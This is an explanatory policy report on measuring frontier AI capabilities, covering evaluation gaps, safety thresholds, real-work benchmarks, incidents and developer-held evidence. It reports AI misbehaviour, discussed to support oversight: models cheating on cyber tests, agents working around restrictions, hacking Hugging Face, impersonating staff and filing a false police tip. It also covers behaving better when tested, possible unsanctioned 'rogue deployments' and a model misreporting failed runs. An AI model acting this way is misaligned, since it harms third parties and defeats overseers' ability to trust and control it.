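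The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators get from a model and the best it could do. Evaluators sometimes create this gap by leaving out simple techniques. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its earlier evaluations had not let the model reason step by step or had not picked the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models.

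Too little computation can have the same effect. AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to keep improving with more tokens.

A model can also fail for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range (a simulated network) for testing attacks on industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model had got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI reported that a later version of the same model completed the range in three of ten attempts. Further training may have added the ability, so this doesn't prove that the April version had it. But a regulator who had recorded that Mythos Preview could not complete the range would soon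 have been wrong about a model with the same name.

Safety training also makes capabilities harder to measure, because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do. To reduce this problem, Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so its score may be a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

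Precautions during a test can widen the gap too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access in some cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it. After some agents acted against real people outside the test, AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, then resumed most of its work with tighter internet controls. These controls are sensible, but a model without an attacker's usual tools may do worse than it would in a real attack.

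Successes can also mislead, because a high score may partly reflect shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five frontier models in one set of AISI cyber tests tried to get round the rules. Evaluators can often detect such shortcuts by reading the logs.

### What a negative result does to a probability

Legislators can estimate how much a negative test result should reassure them. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The test misses the ability 40% of the time when it is present, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent.

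Imagine 1,000 models in this position. About 300 have the ability, and the test misses 120 of them. The other 700 don't have it, and the test correctly clears 665. That makes 785 negative results, of which 120 come from dangerous models:

120 / (120 + 665) ≈ 0.15.

The negative result halves the probability, from 30% to about 15%. A positive result changes it much more, raising it to about 84%, because 180 of the 215 models that the test flags have the ability.

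The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate and on how often the test misses. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Probability before the test | After a negative result, if the test misses 10% | If it misses 40% | If it misses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 30% | 4% | 15% | 27% |
| 60% | 14% | 39% | 56% |

The biology trial, for example, had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would miss such an effect 64% of the time. Suppose someone had put a 30% chance on the models doubling beginners' odds and a 70% chance on their making no difference. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the trial's negative result should lower the 30% only to about 22%.

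More tests help if they would fail for different reasons. A second negative result from an independent test of the same quality would reduce the 15% to about 7%. But if both tests used the same poor scaffold, the second would add almost no information. This is a good reason for a separate team to test the model with its own methods, instead of the first team repeating its work.

Evaluators rarely know how often their tests miss a dangerous ability. They can estimate the rate by having two teams test the same model and comparing what they find, or by retesting an old model with newer scaffolds. A witness who says that a model "passed its safety tests" should be able to describe any such checks. Whether 15% is low enough depends on the harm and on the rule under discussion.

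### Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Several AI companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards when their models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks have influenced laws in California, New York and the EU.

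A threshold can require extra safeguards only once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or it can require them until tests show that the ability is absent. When the tests are inconclusive, the first rule allows release with lighter protections, while the second requires the extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force in May 2025, took the second approach and allowed Anthropic to release a model with its standard protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

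A company may at first be unable to rule out an ability and later show that its model has it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might reach this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it did.

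Astra had scored 100% on an existing hacking benchmark, but OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor. Experts then gave Astra a well-protected browser and operating system, in which it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

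Biologists have no comparable way to show whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, because a direct demonstration would require making a weapon. They have to rely on knowledge tests, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work, so a model can stay near the threshold for a long time without anyone showing whether it has crossed it.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could significantly help people with modest resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that a later model might.

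Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 although it wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed those protections. The company added classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. It also tightened security with more than 100 controls to make the model harder to steal. If further tests had shown that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could have removed or adjusted the protections.

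Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that preparations had begun before Opus 4, because the company expected its upcoming models to be increasingly likely to reach the threshold. Acting early gave it time to improve the safeguards before they were essential. The downsides were also limited. The classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate questions and used some extra computing, but Anthropic could still sell the model. The case is therefore a good precedent for requiring moderate safeguards under uncertainty, but a much weaker one for banning a model.

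Later tests did not resolve the uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial it had supported gave unclear results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger, but it admitted that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

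Anthropic rewrote its policy that month. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires publishing a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic has kept changing the policy. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Anyone comparing its judgments over time needs to check which definition applied to each.

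The same uncertainty now applies to the higher biological threshold, CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch. In one exercise, though, teams of biologists without specialist training in plant disease used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell their plans from specialists' plans.

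The summary of Anthropic's September report says that Mythos 5.1 has the CB-1 ability, which covers much the same danger as ASL-3. The detailed section is more cautious, saying that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the threshold and that Anthropic treats its recent models as if they do. Sixteen months after releasing Opus 4, the company was still applying the safeguards because it could not rule the danger out.

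## Evidence from real work, field studies and incidents

Evaluators decide almost everything about a test, including the task, the model's tools and what counts as success. In real work, these depend on customers, colleagues and old software, and a system that does well on the test may do much worse there. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons for the gap. Researchers often design benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, with little thought to how people would perform on them. They also prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

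Results at work can also be better than test scores. The agents in METR's study of code changes had only one attempt, but a programmer at work can send a poor change back with comments and get a better one.

Legislators can therefore check test scores against evidence from real work, and the reverse. If a model scores well at repairing programs but the hospital's payroll faults take as long to fix as before, the test may measure the wrong thing, or the delay may come from a part of the job that people still do. If the hospital's engineers can do much more with the model than you would expect from its scores, the testers probably set it up badly.

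### Tests made from paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 240 paid projects completed by professionals in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours, and some had taken more than 100. An agent receives the original instructions and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

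In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. The evaluators found that 45.6% of the agents' work was poor quality and 35.7% was incomplete. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the project required eight minutes. The July figures in the table come from Import AI (2026), a newsletter, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

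| Results published | Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

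The margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about six points either way, so its lead is real. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by about one project.

The best AI model on the RLI fails at nearly six in ten freelance projects, but the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. A lobbyist could truthfully cite the first figure to a committee and a campaigner the second. The failure rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to hand over a project today, and the rate of improvement is more useful to someone drafting a law that takes effect in 2028. Neither figure covers work that involves talking to clients or managing a team, because the RLI leaves it out.

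The pass rate is likely to jump suddenly because a project that is nearly right scores the same as an empty file. Mazeika and colleagues also had people compare different agents' work, and newer models generally did better even though almost none of their projects passed. Quality was already rising in 2025, but the pass rate hardly reflected it. People also keep citing old figures. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on the article by Hong, Burnham and Bye still gave 2.5% as the best agent's result, four months after Fable 5 had scored 16.1%.

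The RLI is also a check on METR's time horizons. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time at work that takes a person roughly a week. If that held for freelance work, the model should complete well over half of the RLI's projects, since most took a professional much less than a week, but it completes only about a fifth. METR's tasks are mostly technical work that a computer can mark, while many RLI projects need someone to look at a drawing or listen to a recording and notice what is wrong with it.

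Epoch AI's staff tried a similar test on their own jobs, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). They marked the results by the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model. In October 2026, the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

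A model that scores 65% doesn't necessarily save 65% of the work, because someone still has to find its mistakes. When Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report, and finding the mistake would have required checking the whole experiment.

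The next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), also covered six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

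The November results could fairly be summarized as "no model can do any of the work," but that would mislead readers who don't know how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Epoch AI had earlier dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain.

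### Programmers' output

Most people who use AI at work do part of the job themselves, so tests of AI agents working alone can't measure how much AI helps them. In one of the best-known experiments on this, run between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

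That result comes from tools that are now well over a year old. METR (2026) tried to update it with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the jobs for which METR had banned AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

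Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 hours out of 100. If the programmer keeps those four out of the trial, the trial will show no time saved. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one it measured. The problem will get worse as the tools improve, because the people who benefit most will be the least willing to give them up.

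METR's pilot of 30 November 2026 avoided this by giving everyone the same job. Participants had to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI. It also used a single task whose result a computer can measure, which is the sort of work AI does best.

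Studies of companies and software markets cover far more people, but it is harder to tell what caused the changes they find. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply bad, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much useful software, because developers who have to double a count can split one change into two.

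MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Both of their figures could be right, because writing code is only part of producing a release. Suppose it accounts for 36% of the time, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, which is a rise of 180%. The time needed for each release falls to

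0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so a team can produce 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3 times as many. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could produce only about 56% more releases (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56), because planning, review and testing would take as long as before. The 36% is only an illustration, but the same arithmetic applies to any job that AI speeds up in part. A small rise in finished products is therefore compatible with a very capable model, and a huge rise in code is compatible with a small economic effect.

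Workers' own estimates are larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that effect, and its earlier trial showed that people's estimates of their own speed-up can be unreliable. People also change which tasks they do when some become easier. A programmer who can make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but the work is hardly more valuable if nobody needed the other nine.

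### Open and covert persuasion

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether AI can change people's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point.

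In the second experiment, a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case also moved opinion by 21 points. So the studies agree that AI can persuade people when it tries to and they are paying attention, but they differ in how the AI was used. The one-point result is a reason to doubt that slipping arguments into everyday chats has much effect, and it weakens the case for a rule aimed at that practice. It has little bearing on a rule for AI canvassers that openly ask for votes or money. A small average effect could still matter if one company controlled a popular chatbot. Among ten million users, a one-point shift is equivalent to 100,000 people changing sides.

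### Demonstrations and their denominators

One good demonstration is enough to prove that a system can do something. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), a professor of entrepreneurship describes asking the model to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. From a single request, and with no public instructions to follow, the model worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games.

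Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. The model considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a plan for selling sales leads. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, so the experiment is evidence only about planning.

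Audiences also tend to see only the best attempt. When Mollick had the model recreate a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but joyless and the next was a childish game. The final website was good because he kept asking for revisions. He reported the failures, but a company launching a product has a strong incentive to leave them out.

To estimate how often a system succeeds, a legislator needs to know how many attempts it made. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

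A 9% success rate is valuable in research mathematics because mathematicians can discard the failures and keep the successes permanently. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can verify. Checking still matters, as shown when OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

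These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know, but weak evidence about how well AI does jobs in which nobody can quickly recognise a right answer, such as choosing a policy or caring for a patient.

### Capability and propensity in incidents

Incidents can provide evidence about what an AI system tends to do as well as what it can do. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

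In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The incident is evidence of propensity. It adds nothing to what people knew about AI capabilities, because filling in a web form takes almost no skill and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available. If a regulator had required safeguards only for the most capable models, they would not have applied to Haiku 4.5.

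OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an incident Senator Sanders cited when he announced his bill. It is evidence of both capability and propensity, because the agents were able to break into a real company's systems and did so during a safety exercise in which that was not the goal. METR has independently investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. This matters because an account of the damage alone isn't enough to distinguish capability from propensity.

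A failed attempt reveals more about an AI system's propensities than its capabilities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the organisation's website and impersonated its staff during another company's evaluation. The agents were evidently willing to try, but they reached no private data.

Incidents, like demonstrations, are hard to interpret without knowing how many runs they came from. Ten unwanted actions in a hundred runs would make an agent unusable, while ten in ten million might be tolerable if the damage were small. The count is also likely to be too low, because it includes only the incidents somebody notices. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the false tip in the Philadelphia case took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called unacceptable.

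Even so, incidents are hard to replace as evidence of propensity. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems can usually detect that they are being tested, and they behave better when they do. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because something about the setting looked fake. A real website gives a model no such clue, which is a good argument for incident reporting.

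### Does slow adoption limit the danger?

A common argument against early regulation is that AI systems' abilities have no effect until people use them. Hospitals take years to replace software, staff need training, and someone has to accept liability when an agent makes a mistake. On this view, even a very capable model would affect the economy gradually, giving governments time to respond to problems as they appeared.

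The 30% rise in software releases fits this argument, and so do surveys of workers. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked workers about ten kinds of task, and one in five said that AI now did most or all of at least one that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common was analysing data, at 7.1%. That is a real change, but most workers reported no such handover. Adoption isn't always slow, though. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

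Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest a different explanation for the small economic effect. Employers can't hand over a task while the model meets only 65% of the standard, they argue, because someone still has to find and fix every mistake. If they are right, what looks like slow adoption is partly a lack of capability, and use could rise quickly once models pass the standard, as it did for the chart-making task at Epoch AI.

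The main reply to the adoption argument is that misuse needs very few adopters, and criminals can start using an agent without a purchasing committee's approval. If twenty hospitals in a large country used an agent for payroll, the effect would be too small to notice in national statistics. But if twenty criminals each used one to make 50 attempts on hospital networks, and one attempt in twenty worked, they would break into a hospital 50 times. At $1,000 an attempt, they would spend $1 million in total.

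Some parts of an attack already cost about that much. In a controlled test summarised by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It built them by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Actual harm has been slower to appear. According to Epoch AI's data, which Stewart links to, the number of cyber incidents has been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. This counts against predictions of an immediate wave of AI attacks. It could mean that safeguards work, that defenders have gained as much as attackers, or that criminals also take time to adopt new tools. The incident count doesn't show which explanation is right, and the last would offer only temporary reassurance.

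The reply applies only to harms that a few people can cause, such as ransom attacks and biological weapons. Job losses and mistakes by agents that run payrolls grow with the number of organisations using the systems, so slow adoption does give governments more time to deal with them.

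## Evidence that only the developers hold

Legislators who want to know what the strongest AI systems are doing often have to rely on developers' figures that outsiders can't check. For example, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours a day, which is possible because a researcher can run several agents at once. Only OpenAI could have counted those hours.

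### Why public models give an outdated picture

A developer's staff usually have access to a stronger model than its customers do. The company trains a model, uses it internally, tests it, adds safeguards, and then either releases it or decides not to. For example, when OpenAI posted its 722 mathematical manuscripts, it had not released the model behind them.

Staff can also use far more computing than outsiders. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some used up to $23,000. A university group with $50,000 to spend could match the median researcher's use for about three weeks. Extra computing raised scores in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, so a group on a small budget may underestimate even a model it can use freely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D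 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes one commentator's rough estimate that companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing as the public does.

Suppose a company's staff start using a model in January, the public gets it in April, and an institute publishes test results for it in June. By then the staff may be using its successor. If time horizons inside the company double every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest public measurements, then after five months the successor's horizon will be about 2.6 times the one the institute reports (2^(5/3.6) ≈ 2.6). A statement that AI cannot yet do some task could therefore be false on the day the institute publishes it, even if the test was excellent.

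People who see only the scores of public models can also miss a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz says they could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Scores for the company's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

Some risks also arise before release. In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found it plausible that the companies' own agents could have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate without any person knowing about it, and that they might have had a reason to do so. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover this risk.

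### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside companies. Anthropic let METR look for that evidence between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to assess how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results, and data on training computation, headcount and AI use. It controlled its own methods and conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Twice as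 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that models the company never released would fit on the same timeline as public ones. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

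The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A fairly slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

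From this and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because better AI can keep helping to build better AI, whereas a company can hire a large group of researchers only so often. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest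 factor.

### Does a twelvefold speed-up make sense?

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the number is less absurd than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

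Her argument starts from the fact that models improve through both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If both matter equally, then

speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × computing).

If computing power grows no faster than before, speeding up research two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimate rises to about ten times as much because the easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster.

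Other estimates are much lower. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's staff and put the true speed-up at around 1.5. Because estimates of the productivity gain needed to double progress range from 3.5 to ten times, nobody can work out the pace of a company's progress from how fast its staff feel they are working. Counting code doesn't solve the problem. METR says in its July note that AI may use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and that researchers may be writing code that hardly matters because it has become so easy to produce.

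### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

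Cotra says the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the current pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

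Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. When the chair of a UK House of Commons committee asked about them, the company refused to provide the full report or the missing information. In its letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the details, since publication could speed up the race that worries many legislators, but that reason is weaker for refusing a committee that could read them in private.

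Outsiders with unusual access think AI is already speeding up research at a leading company, and the company broadly agrees. This gives legislators a strong reason to require more information. The estimated twofold speedup is much less certain, so it would be a poor basis for a legal limit on the pace of research. Their assessment also covers only one company, and most of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Research that depends on choosing the right question may have sped up much less.

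### What OpenAI's percentages count

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks its own researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, in which an agent watches for faults while a model trains, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

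The 46% is the share of the tasks researchers chose to delegate in which nobody had to step in, so it does not measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does. If researchers keep the hardest problems for themselves, those problems are not counted.

The rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers delegated only the two kinds of task just mentioned. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring, the overall success rate would be 36% (0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25). If three-fifths were monitoring, it would be 57%, with the agents no better at either task. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so the increase could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

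The charts in OpenAI's September report, by contrast, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

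Other figures from inside the companies measure different things again:

| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 46% | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished without help | Researchers choose which tasks to delegate |
| OpenAI: 5.7 workdays | Agents' running time per researcher per day | An agent can run all day and produce nothing useful |
| Anthropic: 26% in August, from under 1% in February | Share of AI research and development work that Claude "led", doing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision | Claude itself generated some of the ratings |
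| Anthropic's staff: 12 times | How much faster staff felt at their own work | Informal poll |
| METR: 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index, compared with the earlier rate | Covers mostly well-specified tasks |

OpenAI's figures are still useful because they come from real work and include failures. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly two to three hours, far below the working week that METR found on its cleaner tasks. OpenAI's researchers also complained that their agents had poor research judgment. In interviews about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited those ideas to people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

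### Reasons to overstate and to understate

An AI company that wants investors has a reason to make its models sound powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared. The sale could be the largest ever, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A finding that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed could attract investors as well as frighten legislators.

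A company may also exaggerate danger to get rules that hurt its rivals. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If the rules cost each company $20 million a year, one with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

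Supporters of the plan can reply that it would also bind Anthropic and let the government stop the company's own training runs. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which is odd if the aim was to hurt them. These are good replies to the charge that Anthropic wants to handicap its main competitors, but weaker ones to the charge that the leading companies would all gain if newcomers couldn't catch up. The strength of that second charge depends largely on whether the law exempts small developers. Neither charge can settle whether Anthropic's evidence is true, because both concern motive.

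Companies also have reasons to understate what their systems can do. Admitting to a dangerous ability could invite restrictions or lawsuits, or trigger duties under a company's own policy. For example, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which would be met if AI caused progress to be about twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much.

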